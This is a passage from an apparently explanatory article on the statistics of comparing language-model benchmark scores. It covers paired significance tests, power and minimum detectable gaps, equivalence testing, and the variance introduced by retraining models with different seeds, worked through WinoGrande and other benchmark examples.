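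The exact p-value in the last row is 1.00 because 121 to 120 is the most even split possible for an odd number of items, so any other result would have been at least as lopsided. This does not prove that the two models are equal, since the interval still allows a true gap of more than two points in either direction. Although their scores are nearly identical, one model was right and the other wrong on 241 items, or 19% of the test.

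All these calculations treat the items as independent, but the sentences in each of the 284 twin pairs are not independent of each other. Miller's clustered formula handles this when applied to the +1, 0 and −1 differences instead of the scores, but it requires the results for each twin. Without them, we can still work out the extremes of the standard error for Gemma and Llama if we assume that discordant items are equally common among twins and other sentences. If both twins always had the same difference, the standard error would rise from 1.06 points to 1.27. If the twins' differences always cancelled, it would fall to about 0.78, and the gap would be 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is still not significant.

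### When two tests disagree

Gemma and Llama also both answered the 10,042 items in HellaSwag. Gemma alone was right on 295 and Llama alone on 249, a gap of 0.46 percentage points. The gap is not significant in an unpaired comparison, where the p-value is about 0.40. The p-value is 0.049 with McNemar's test and 0.054 with the exact test, so the gap is significant at the 0.05 level only with McNemar's test.

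Kotawala tried four methods on this pair. McNemar's test rejected equality, and so did the mid-p test, a version of the exact test that counts only half the probability of the observed split. The exact test did not, and the paired bootstrap interval included zero. The bootstrap result is probably due to rounding. The normal formula puts the lower end of the interval about 0.3 of an item above zero, but a resampled gap is always a whole number of items, so the lower end of the bootstrap interval can easily be exactly zero.

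To compare the methods more generally, Kotawala simulated 1,500 comparisons in each of five settings. When the models were equally accurate, every method's false-alarm rate stayed within about a percentage point of 5%. When there was a true gap that should have been found 80% of the time, McNemar's test, the mid-p test and the bootstrap typically found it 79% of the time, and the exact and continuity-corrected tests 76%. The exact test is therefore slightly more likely to miss a real gap, which is enough to explain the disagreement.

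The difference between p-values of 0.049 and 0.054 is not evidence about the models. If a single discordant item had gone to Llama instead of Gemma, McNemar's test would have given 0.059, and the tests would not have disagreed about significance. A sensible report would give the gap with its interval, 0.0 to 0.9 points, and describe the evidence as borderline. The tester should choose a test before seeing the results, rather than run several and report the one with the preferred verdict. For the six other pairs in Kotawala's data with gaps of two points or less, including the three on WinoGrande, the gap was not significant under any of the four methods.

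### When only the accuracies are available

Results tables rarely come with item-by-item results, and nobody can recover $b$ and $c$ from two accuracies. Wang offers a rule of thumb for this situation: the variance of the paired differences is usually close to $p(1-p)$, which is the variance of a single model's results. The standard error of a gap is then about the same as the standard error of one score:

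$$\text{SE}_{A-B} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The evidence comes from more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. Wang left out pairs with obviously large gaps and plotted the paired standard error of each remaining pair against accuracy. On most tests, the points lie close to the curve that the rule predicts. Wang's results site also covers two tests in which models repair real software. On SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks), the standard error is 2.2 points for a single score and 1.9 for the gap between two models. On SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks), the figures are 1.6 and 1.5.

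Wang explains this by the way difficulty varies between items. If two similar models have the same probability $u$ of answering a given item correctly, and their answers are otherwise independent, the chance that exactly one of them is right is $2u(1-u)$. This is largest for items of medium difficulty and close to zero for very easy or very hard ones. The average over items would be $2p(1-p)$ if all items were equally difficult, in which case pairing would gain nothing, and zero if $u$ were always 0 or 1. Wang found that real tests fall between these cases, with many items near each extreme, and that a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$ describes the spread of $u$ well. The average of $2u(1-u)$ over that distribution is exactly $p(1-p)$.

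For the three WinoGrande pairs, the rule gives standard errors of 1.17, 1.17 and 1.18 points, close to the actual values of 1.06, 1.18 and 1.23. The rule implies that the unpaired variance is twice the paired variance. Across Kotawala's full set of 40 comparisons on four tests, the median ratio of unpaired to paired variance was 2.15, and half of the pairs fell between 1.60 and 2.75. For those pairs, the rule's standard error is at most about 17% too large or 11% too small.

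Under Wang's rule, if a published table prints one standard error after each score and both models answered the same items, error bars that don't overlap mean that the gap is probably significant. The bars separate when the gap exceeds two standard errors, which is just above the rule's threshold of 1.96. The two thresholds are close by coincidence, and this check does not work with 95% intervals.

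The rule is least accurate for near-identical models, such as two versions of one model with slightly different fine-tuning. For example, Kotawala compared CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 academic questions. The two models disagree on only 52 questions, with one right on 32 and the other on 20. The rule gives a standard error of 0.42 points, but the actual standard error is 0.06. The gap of 0.10 points is not significant (p = 0.10), but it is much closer to significance than the rule implies.

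On WinoGrande, two such models might disagree on just 20 items and split them 15 to 5. Their gap of 0.8 points would be significant, with an exact p-value of 0.04, even though Gemma's lead of 1.34 points over Llama is not. A gap below one point can therefore carry information about two particular sets of trained weights. (Whether the training recipe behind one of them is better is another matter.)

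HellaSwag is a milder exception. Gemma's score there has a standard error of 0.38 points, while the paired error for Gemma and Llama is 0.23. This seems to be a property of the test and not just of these two models. *Eval-Arena*, an earlier project by Wang and several colleagues, compared thousands of pairs of models and found that gaps become significant at 0.4 to 0.5 points on HellaSwag and at 1.3 to 1.5 on PIQA. For models with 80% accuracy, the rule would put these thresholds at about 0.8 and 1.8. The *Eval-Arena* table has no figures for WinoGrande.

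In these cases the rule is too cautious, so a gap that passes it can be trusted. Near the level of guessing, the rule is too lenient. Wang observed on MMLU that weak models' results are almost independent of each other, which makes sense because random guesses are unrelated. The unpaired formula then applies, and the true standard error is about 1.4 times what the rule predicts. On WinoGrande this affects small models with scores in the fifties. For two models that are purely guessing, the standard error of the gap is 2.0 points, compared with the 1.4 the rule predicts.

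### Software

Anyone with the item-by-item results can run these tests in a few lines of Python. The statistics library statsmodels has a McNemar function that takes the two-by-two table of counts. It runs the exact test by default, and the user can choose the chi-squared version instead, which includes the continuity correction unless it is turned off. The machine learning library mlxtend has a similar function, *mcnemar*, that offers both versions.

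More recent packages are designed for language model results. Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026) reads the output files of the Language Model Evaluation Harness directly and returns the accuracy gap, a bootstrap interval and a p-value. Its McNemar test is exact for fewer than 25 discordant items and uses the continuity correction otherwise. It also has a paired permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each item's difference many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. For right-or-wrong scores, this amounts to the exact McNemar test, because items on which the models agree have a difference of zero and flipping the sign has no effect. Kotawala's llm-power includes the paired bootstrap, and Bowyer and colleagues provide Bayesian intervals for small tests in bayes_evals.

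All of these programs need the two models' results in the same order. A mistake is easy to miss because shuffling one file doesn't change the accuracies or the gap; $b-c$ always equals the difference in total correct answers. Shuffling does change the number of discordant items. For Gemma and Llama, that number would rise from 179 to roughly 438, the count expected if their mistakes were unrelated, and the standard error would go back up to 1.65 points. A discordant count that high for two good models is a reason to check the files before trusting the test.

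## The smallest gap a benchmark can detect

Gemma-7B's lead of 1.34 points over Llama-3-8B on WinoGrande is not significant. The two models may be equally accurate, or 1,267 items may be too few to reveal a real difference of that size. Judging the second explanation requires knowing how often a test of this length would detect such a difference if it existed.

### Power and the minimum detectable gap

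The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the true gap has a given size. Power depends on that size because large gaps are easier to detect than small ones.

Suppose Gemma's true lead over Llama is one point. The paired standard error is 1.06 points, so a measured gap has to exceed 1.96 × 1.06, or about 2.1 points, to be significant at the 5% level. A tester who repeated the comparison on many fresh sets of 1,267 items would find a significant gap only about 16% of the time.

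Researchers usually regard 80% power as adequate, and the minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that reaches it. Call the true gap $\delta$ and its paired standard error $s$. Measured gaps follow a normal curve centred on $\delta$ with standard deviation $s$, and 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For 80% of measured gaps to be significant, that point has to coincide with the threshold of 1.96 standard errors:

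$$\delta - 0.84\,s = 1.96\,s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta_{\min} = 2.80\,s.$$

Power falls quickly below this level. It is about 50% for a true gap of two standard errors and 17% for a gap of one (Gelman and Carlin, 2014, *Beyond Power Calculations*).

If a share $d$ of the $n$ items is discordant, the paired standard error is close to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The minimum detectable gap is therefore about $2.80\sqrt{d/n}$. Solving for $n$ gives the number of items needed to detect a given gap:

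$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}.$$

The table shows the results of both formulas for WinoGrande. The first row represents two closely related models, and the other rows use the actual counts for two of Kotawala's model pairs.

| Discordant items | Minimum detectable gap with 1,267 items | Items needed for 2 points | Items needed for 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 points | 980 | 3,900 |
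| 14.1% (Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B) | 3.0 points | 2,800 | 11,100 |
| 19.0% (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B) | 3.4 points | 3,700 | 14,900 |

Reliably detecting a one-point gap between models like Gemma and Llama would take about 11,000 items, almost the entire filtered WinoGrande collection. Detecting a half-point gap would take four times as many.

When only the accuracies are available, we can use Wang's rule of thumb and replace $d$ with $p(1-p)$. For models near 75%, the minimum detectable gap is then about 12 points on COPA (100 items), 7.3 on the Winograd Schema Challenge (273) and 2.8 on PIQA (1,838). The gap shrinks as accuracy rises, because strong models have fewer items left to disagree on. On WinoGrande, it falls from 3.4 points at 75% accuracy to 2.4 at 90%.

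### Planning the number of items

The number of questions needed to detect a gap can depend more on the share of discordant items than on the size of the gap. In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data, calme-3.2-78b leads calme-3.1-78b by 1.18 points, and the two disagree on only 3% of the questions. Detecting that gap takes about 1,700 questions. Reflection-70B leads Arcee-Blitz by more, 1.88 points, but these two disagree on 26% of the questions, so detecting the gap takes about 5,800.

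Kotawala also tested whether the formula gives enough items to reach the intended power. For three pairs of models with gaps between 6 and 10 points, Kotawala drew the number of items required by the formula at random from the real results, ran McNemar's test and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The test was significant in 80% to 83% of the trials. With a fifth fewer items, it was significant in only 69% to 72%.

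Miller uses an equivalent formula to recommend that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. In the example behind this advice, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 for the paired differences, when its assumptions imply 1/12, which would lower the requirement to about 730 questions. But 1/9 is realistic for questions scored right or wrong, where it corresponds to two models disagreeing on 11% of questions, so the advice is sound for gaps of about three points. Detecting a one-point gap would take about 8,700 questions by the same calculation.

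A common shortcut can give half the number of items needed. Many power calculators handle only two independent groups, so a user may multiply a calculator's output by $1-\rho$ to allow for pairing, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results. For two models with similar accuracy $p$, the variance of the paired difference is $2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$, with a factor of 2 because both models' scores vary. If the calculator's figure reflects the variance of only one score, that factor is missing and the result is half what it should be.

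Kotawala's example has accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30. The correct number is 1,028 items, but the shortcut gives 515. Kotawala lists the program G\*Power and the R package pwr among the tools that lead to this mistake. That is doubtful for pwr, because its function for two proportions includes the factor of two, but accidentally choosing a one-sample function would have the same effect. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with 80% power, a correct calculator should return about 1,470 items per group, and an answer near 736 means that the factor is missing. A benchmark with only the halved number of items would have about 50% power. The formula with $d$ avoids the problem because it needs no correlation.

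### How often published gaps are too small

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examines statistical power in GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests. It estimates how often a new model would agree with the best existing one, calculates the minimum detectable gap for each test, and compares that gap with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record.

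| Test | Items | Minimum detectable gap (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (based on Winograd schemas) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |

On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed improvement was well below what the test could reliably detect. Most of the papers reported no significance test on these data. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power, and they suggested no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models. These figures rest on predicted rates of agreement because item-by-item results were unavailable for most of the papers.

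Kotawala compared five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using their actual results on four tests: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Five models form ten pairs, so the four tests give 40 comparisons. Kotawala calls a gap "unresolved" if the test has too few items to detect a true gap of that size with 80% power.

| Measured gap | Pairs | Unresolved |
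|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 |

All seven gaps of two points or less are unresolved, including the three on WinoGrande. Resolving the four gaps between one and two points would take a median of 4.2 times as many items as the test contains. The smallest detectable gap depends on the length of the test and on how often the models disagree, so neither two nor five points is a general boundary. MMLU-Pro, for example, has 12,032 questions, enough to comfortably resolve the 1.18-point gap between the two calme models.

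"Resolved" is a stricter standard than "significant". A gap is significant at 1.96 standard errors but resolved only at 2.80, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. The HellaSwag gap between Gemma and Llama is significant, with a p-value of 0.049, but unresolved, because detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take 20,255 items, about twice as many as HellaSwag has. If the true gap were equal to the measured one, a repeat with the same number of new items would be significant only about half the time.

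### Showing that two models are equal

Failing to detect a gap between two models is not evidence that they are equally good. To show that they are, one must first set the largest difference that would still count as equal, then show that the true gap is smaller than this margin. The usual method is an equivalence test. At the 5% level, two models count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin.

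Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B differ by a single item on WinoGrande, but this result doesn't quite establish that their accuracies are within two points of each other. The 90% interval for the gap runs from −1.9 to 2.1 points, slightly past the two-point margin. Because there are so many items that only one of the two models answers correctly, a benchmark would need about 4,100 items to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within that margin, even if the true gap were zero.

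The issue comes up most often with compressed models, whose developers store the weights less precisely to save memory and then report that accuracy has barely changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected published item-by-item results for such models and their originals. On WinoGrande, the median pair disagreed on 9.2% of items, and a pair at the upper quartile disagreed on 22.1%. Singh calculates that establishing equivalence within two points takes 1,416 items for the median pair and 3,422 for the upper-quartile pair. The formula counts only the risk that the confidence interval crosses one end of the margin, but it can cross either end, so these numbers of items give about a 60% chance of success instead of the intended 80%. An 80% chance takes about 2,000 items for the median pair and 4,700 for the upper-quartile pair, so WinoGrande's 1,267 are too few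 for either. Both figures are minimums, because they assume a true gap of exactly zero.

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None came with a margin, set in advance, for the largest gap that would still count as a match. The claims could still be true, but without a margin their meaning is unclear.

### Power calculated from the measured gap

Power calculated after the fact, by treating the measured gap as the true one, is not evidence that the gap is real. For Gemma and Llama, this "observed power" is 25%, and a developer might cite it to argue that the test was too weak and the improvement is probably real.

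*The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that this calculation adds nothing, because observed power is the p-value in another form. In a test like this, a p-value of 0.20 always gives an observed power of 25%, and 0.05 always gives about 50%. Every non-significant gap therefore has low observed power, whether or not the models differ.

Among non-significant results, higher observed power goes with a lower p-value, which is stronger evidence of a difference. Some researchers therefore get it backwards when they conclude from a non-significant result with fairly high observed power that there is probably no difference. Hoenig and Heisey also warn against treating the minimum detectable gap as an upper limit on the true gap. Once the data are in, the confidence interval is the right guide to which gaps remain plausible. For Gemma and Llama, the 95% interval extends to 3.4 points,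 although the minimum detectable gap is 3.0.

Kotawala's "unresolved" label also uses the measured gap, so it seems open to the same objection. Kotawala replies that the calculation only describes the benchmark, by giving the number of items that a gap of the displayed size would require, and is not an argument about whether a ranking is true. Kotawala also concedes that for a single pair the label adds no information beyond the p-value.

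The required number of items, 6,152 for Gemma and Llama, looks more precise than it is. If the true gap were 3.4 points, at the top of the confidence interval, about 960 items would be enough. If it were half a point, about 44,000 would be needed. Anyone planning a new test should choose the number of items based on the smallest gap that would matter to them, not on a gap someone has already measured.

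### Why significant gaps tend to be too large

Low power also exaggerates the gaps that reach significance. If the true gap on WinoGrande is one point and the standard error is 1.06 points, a measured gap must exceed about 2.1 points to be significant, so every significant gap is at least twice as large as the true gap.

Gelman and Carlin call the average size of a significant result divided by the true size the exaggeration ratio. They also calculate how often a significant result points in the wrong direction. For a test with WinoGrande's 1,267 items and the standard error for Gemma and Llama, the normal distribution gives these values:

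| True gap (points) | Power | Average significant gap (points) | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong model ahead, among significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 1 | 16% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1% |
| 2 | 47% | 2.9 | 1.4 | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 81% | 3.4 | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

The average significant gap is between 2.5 and 3.4 points in every row, although the true gaps differ by a factor of six. A significant lead of 2.5 points on WinoGrande is therefore poor evidence about the size of the improvement, even when it is good evidence about which model is better. Using more items reduces this exaggeration. In an example from Card and colleagues, two models disagree on 10% of items and have a true gap of two points. With 500 items, the power is about 25% and significant gaps average 1.9 times the true gap. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and significant gaps average only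 1.1 times the true gap.

Measured gaps would be right on average if developers published every comparison, but the reported gaps are exaggerated when developers publish or emphasise only the statistically significant ones.

Many clinical trials have the same problem. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) analysed 23,747 trials and estimated that the median trial had a power of only 13% for the true effect of its treatment. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. The paper proposes shrinking each estimate towards zero by an amount based on the results of past trials. Its numbers can't be assumed to hold for language models, where the mix of large and small true differences may be quite different.

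An exaggeration ratio depends on the true gap, which nobody knows. Gelman and Carlin advise taking a plausible value from outside evidence, such as earlier studies, because a value from the data at hand is likely to be exaggerated itself. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that such ratios are less useful than their popularity suggests, and that it is better to report the smallest effect that could have been significant. For Gemma and Llama on WinoGrande, this is 2.1 points, and calculating it doesn't require guessing the true gap. This figure is more practical for a results table, though the ratio better explains why a significant gap so often shrinks when someone repeats the test.

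### What guessing costs

A model can get a WinoGrande item right by luck half the time, which makes real differences look smaller. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the items and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{k}{2}.$$

Knowing the answer to one more item in a hundred therefore raises the score by only half a point. Llama's 77.1% would correspond to knowing 54% of the answers, and Gemma's 78.5% to knowing 57%. The minimum detectable gap of 3.0 points corresponds to a difference of about six points in the percentage of answers known. With four options per question, knowing one more answer in a hundred would raise the score by three quarters of a point.

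Guesses also add noise, because two models that both guess on an item will disagree half the time. For example, two models might both know 50% of the answers, while only A knows another 6%, only B knows another 4%, and neither knows the remaining 40%. If the questions were open-ended and lucky guesses were impossible, the gap would be two points, only one model would be right on 10% of items, and detecting the gap would take about 2,000 items. With two options, the gap shrinks to one point, and the share of items that only one model gets right rises to 25% (half of the 10% that one model knows, plus half of the 40% that neither knows). Detecting the gap then takes about 20,000 items.

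Real models tend to fail on the same sentences, so they don't fit this example exactly. If Gemma and Llama guessed independently on every item they couldn't solve, they would disagree on at least 23% of WinoGrande items, but they disagree on only 14%. The extra noise is therefore smaller than in the example, and the conversion from accuracy to knowledge is only approximate.

A benchmark usually needs many questions even if they are too hard to guess. Wang accepts an exception in the extreme case, since a model that solved an important open problem would impress people with a sample of one. But models will usually fail every question on a test made up of such problems, so the results don't show which model is better. Once models start to solve some of the problems, Wang argues, the test has to meet the same statistical standards as any other.

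## What changes when a model is trained again

Everyone who downloads Gemma-7B gets the same weights, so someone choosing between Gemma and Llama-3-8B doesn't need to consider how Gemma would have turned out if Google had trained it again. But researchers who say that a new dataset or architecture improves WinoGrande accuracy are comparing training recipes. A recipe produces a slightly different model each time someone runs it, because training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order.

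Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, call a trained model an artifact and the recipe used to train it a procedure. To separate the two, they trained BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, 25 times with different training seeds. The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models on most tasks, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than they did on a reading test. Chance and small differences in the training setup could both have contributed. Whatever the cause, a study that used only the original BERT would have misjudged the recipe on those two tasks.

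### Ten runs of a 7B model

The usual reference for larger models is *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 7B, each on the same 210 billion tokens (pieces of words) in the same order. Only the initial weights differed. They saved 21 checkpoints (copies of the unfinished model) during each run, calculated the standard deviation of the ten scores at each checkpoint, and averaged the 21 results.

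| Benchmark | Items | 95% interval from items (points) | Standard error from items (points) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | ± 8.30 | 4.2 | 2.15 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | ± 2.74 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 1,954 | ± 2.21 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | ± 1.99 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | ± 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

Madaan and colleagues point out that the standard deviations across seeds are generally well below the 95% intervals. This makes training-run noise look smaller than it is, because it compares one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors. The standard deviation across seeds is about half of one standard error on all five tests.

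The spread also shrinks as the test gets longer, as the standard error does, and is a tenth as large on HellaSwag as on COPA. This pattern makes sense if retraining mostly changes which items a model gets right, since such changes average out over a long test. If some runs produced models that were a point or two more accurate overall, the spread would stay at a point or two no matter how many items the test had.

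The pattern does not hold for every kind of test. On BIG-Bench Hard, where the model has to write out an answer, the spread was 0.87 points and the standard error only about 0.55. On the same 14,042 MMLU questions, the spread was 0.57 points when the models chose among the letters A to D, and 0.22 when the software compared the probabilities of the answers' text. The models were at chance level with the letters, so a run that happened to pick one letter more often could gain or lose on many questions at once.

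### Estimates for WinoGrande

WinoGrande was not among the 13 benchmarks, but its standard scoring is similar to that of the five tests in the table, where the seed spread was 40% to 57% of the standard error. The same ratio is a reasonable first guess for WinoGrande. Gevers and colleagues list a WinoGrande score of 69.2% for Llama 2 7B, which has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the seed spread would be 0.5 to 0.7 points.

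There is little direct evidence of how much WinoGrande scores change when a model is trained again. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested WinoGrande on 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, but every size scored at about chance. Independent guessing would by itself produce a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so these runs can't show how much a competent model's score varies.

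Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, even though the models disagreed on many questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two runs chose the same answer on two sets of science questions, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5.

Comparing checkpoints from a single run takes less compute than training a model again, and it can indicate which benchmarks have noisy scores across runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across these runs also tended to vary more between the last checkpoints of one run. The R² between the two kinds of noise was 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

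Such a correlation shows that benchmarks that are noisy by one measure tend to be noisy by the other, but the two spreads could still differ in size. Heineman and colleagues also averaged each run's last checkpoints before comparing runs, which removes some of the noise in a single final score.

They measured the checkpoint noise of four OLMo 2 models, an open family from the Allen Institute, using the last 30 checkpoints of each. On WinoGrande, the standard deviation was between 0.7% and 0.9% of the average score. The 13B model scores about 80%, judging by the prediction errors they report for it, so its 0.9% is about 0.7 points. The same conversion gives 0.9 points for ARC-Challenge and 0.3 for PIQA, similar to the seed spreads of 0.80 and 0.41 in Madaan and colleagues' runs. This is only a rough check because the models and evaluation setups differ. A seed spread of 0.5 to 0.7 points on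 WinoGrande is therefore a plausible estimate for an ordinary pretraining run at this scale.

### Small models and short training runs

Researchers often compare training recipes on small models because they can't afford large ones. WinoGrande accuracy is a particularly poor guide for this. Heineman and colleagues took models trained on 25 different datasets and tested whether the ranking of the 150-million-parameter versions predicted the ranking of the 1B versions. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the same one ranked higher at both sizes. This was true for 93% of pairs on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 49.7% on WinoGrande, which is no better than chance.

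*Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares seeds at a somewhat larger scale, using eight seeds of a 1.3B model trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied widely between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. Accuracy on HellaSwag was relatively stable.

Noise at this scale can hide a real improvement. The study was testing Canon layers, an addition to the architecture. According to its sequel, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the gains from Canon layers in the small runs were generally smaller than the variation between seeds. With at least ten times as many tokens and better data, Transformers (the standard architecture) did better with Canon layers than without them in every matched comparison. The sequel's experiments don't separate the effect of the extra tokens from that of the better data.

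*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) suggests one possible reason why scale matters. The study measured how much word predictions differed between models with different seeds at successive points in training. After an early phase of agreement, the models drifted apart, and only the larger ones later moved closer together again. The study was not designed to explain benchmark scores, so the link to accuracy is only a hypothesis.

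Madaan and colleagues varied only the initial weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) suggests that varying the data order too would not have made their figures much larger. It reports a standard deviation in the training objective, or loss, of 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources added as independent errors, the last figure would be about 0.0105, and five models per setting are too few to rule that out.

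### A fine-tuning study with much larger differences

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, August 2026) found far more training-run noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned large models to reason in Greek and tested them on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, commonsense and logic. They had already compared many versions of the training data before they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed.

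| Training seed | Score | Logic part | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range exceeded every data and recipe effect they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. They kept one accuracy result, a 6.9-point difference, because it rested on 15 separately trained models rather than single runs.

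Kirouane and Petrocheilos report an item error of ± 3.4 points and describe the training-run noise as roughly twice as large. The 3.4 is probably half the width of a 95% interval, since a standard error that large would be much too high for 1,000 questions. If so, the standard deviation across seeds, 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times the standard error, whereas in Madaan and colleagues' multiple-choice results it was about half the standard error.

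Most of the contrast comes from the run with seed 43, which did badly on logic and often left out the answer line that the scoring software looks for. Seeds 42 and 44 differ by 0.2 points. If the three parts of the test have equal weight, logic accounts for about 6.5 of the 7.6 points that the seed 43 run lost. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also describe a change of seed that cut one model's accuracy on logic items whose answer was "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, as the model started to answer "unknown" instead. Items with other answers were not affected. Such a shift changes many answers in the same direction, so a longer test would not average it out.

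Under the standard WinoGrande rule a model writes nothing, so it can't lose points for a missing answer line. There is also no "unknown" option for it to shift towards. These are good reasons not to apply the 4.4-point figure to ordinary WinoGrande scores, but they don't hold when a tester asks a model to reason and then write its answer.

Other differences may have contributed. The seed in the Greek study changed the data order as well as the initial weights of the fine-tuned part. The model was also a sparse mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether this design amplifies the noise.

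Fine-tuning does not always produce such large differences. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to solve competition mathematics problems, reports a variation of only 0.3 points over three training runs. Bad runs also occur in pretraining. Two of the ten 410M runs in *PolyPythias* had sudden spikes in their training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Retraining seems to produce small, routine changes in the score and an occasional failed run, so a standard deviation from a few runs depends heavily on whether one of them failed.

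### Why some benchmarks vary more than others

In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probability of the right answer to each item varied across eight of the 410M seeds from *PolyPythias*. HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge had a disproportionate share of the noisiest items, while MMLU, MathQA and CommonsenseQA had mostly stable ones. Difficulty explains part of this, because a probability near 50% has more room to move than one near 0% or 100%. After adjustment for difficulty, HellaSwag still had about three times as much noise as MMLU.

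Haupt and colleagues suggest that near-ties are responsible. HellaSwag and PIQA use wrong answers chosen to seem plausible to a weak model, so the right answer often has only a slightly higher probability than its closest rival. A small change in the weights is then enough to reverse the model's choice.

This result about single items is consistent with the low seed spread of HellaSwag in the 2024 study. That spread was measured on the average of 10,042 items, and a test with noisy items can still have a stable average if it is long enough.

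Haupt and colleagues did not include WinoGrande. Both candidate answers in a WinoGrande item usually fit the sentence, and the benchmark's makers removed items that a simple classifier could predict, so near-ties between the candidates are probably common. If so, WinoGrande would be a fairly short test with noisy items. Results from 410M models may not carry over to larger ones, and Haupt and colleagues say the noise could shrink or grow with scale.

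### Combining the two kinds of error

A comparison of recipes has to allow for both the items and the training runs. Suppose that Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B stand for two recipes, with one run each, and that retraining would change either score with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The paired standard error from the items is 1.06 points. Simply adding the variances gives

$$\sqrt{1.06^2 + 0.7^2 + 0.7^2} = 1.45 \text{ points}.$$

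A standard error of 1.45 points is too large because it counts part of the noise twice. Two runs of one recipe can score differently on the same 1,267 items because their true accuracies differ, or because each happens to get a few items right that the other gets wrong. The item error of 1.06 points already includes the second effect, so only the spread of the true accuracies has to be added. The correct standard error is therefore between 1.06 and 1.45 points.

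With several runs per recipe, we can separate the two parts. Suppose each recipe has $k$ runs, and every run answers the same $n$ items.

1. For each recipe, calculate the standard deviation $s$ of its $k$ scores.
2. Find the average share of items on which two runs of the same recipe disagree, meaning that one is right and the other wrong. Half of that share is $f$.
3. Estimate the variance of the true accuracies as $r^2 = s^2 - f/n$, or zero if this comes out negative.
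4. For each item, average the results over the runs of each recipe and subtract one average from the other. Let $V$ be the variance of these $n$ differences.

The standard error of the gap between recipes A and B is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V}{n} + \frac{r_A^2 + r_B^2}{k}}.$$

In an invented WinoGrande example, two recipes are each trained three times. The runs of recipe A get 949, 958 and 966 items right, and those of recipe B get 931, 940 and 948. Average accuracy is 75.6% for A and 74.2% for B, a gap of 1.4 points. For both recipes, $s$ is 0.67 points. Suppose that $V$ is 0.053 and that two runs of the same recipe disagree on 10% of items, so $f$ is 0.05.

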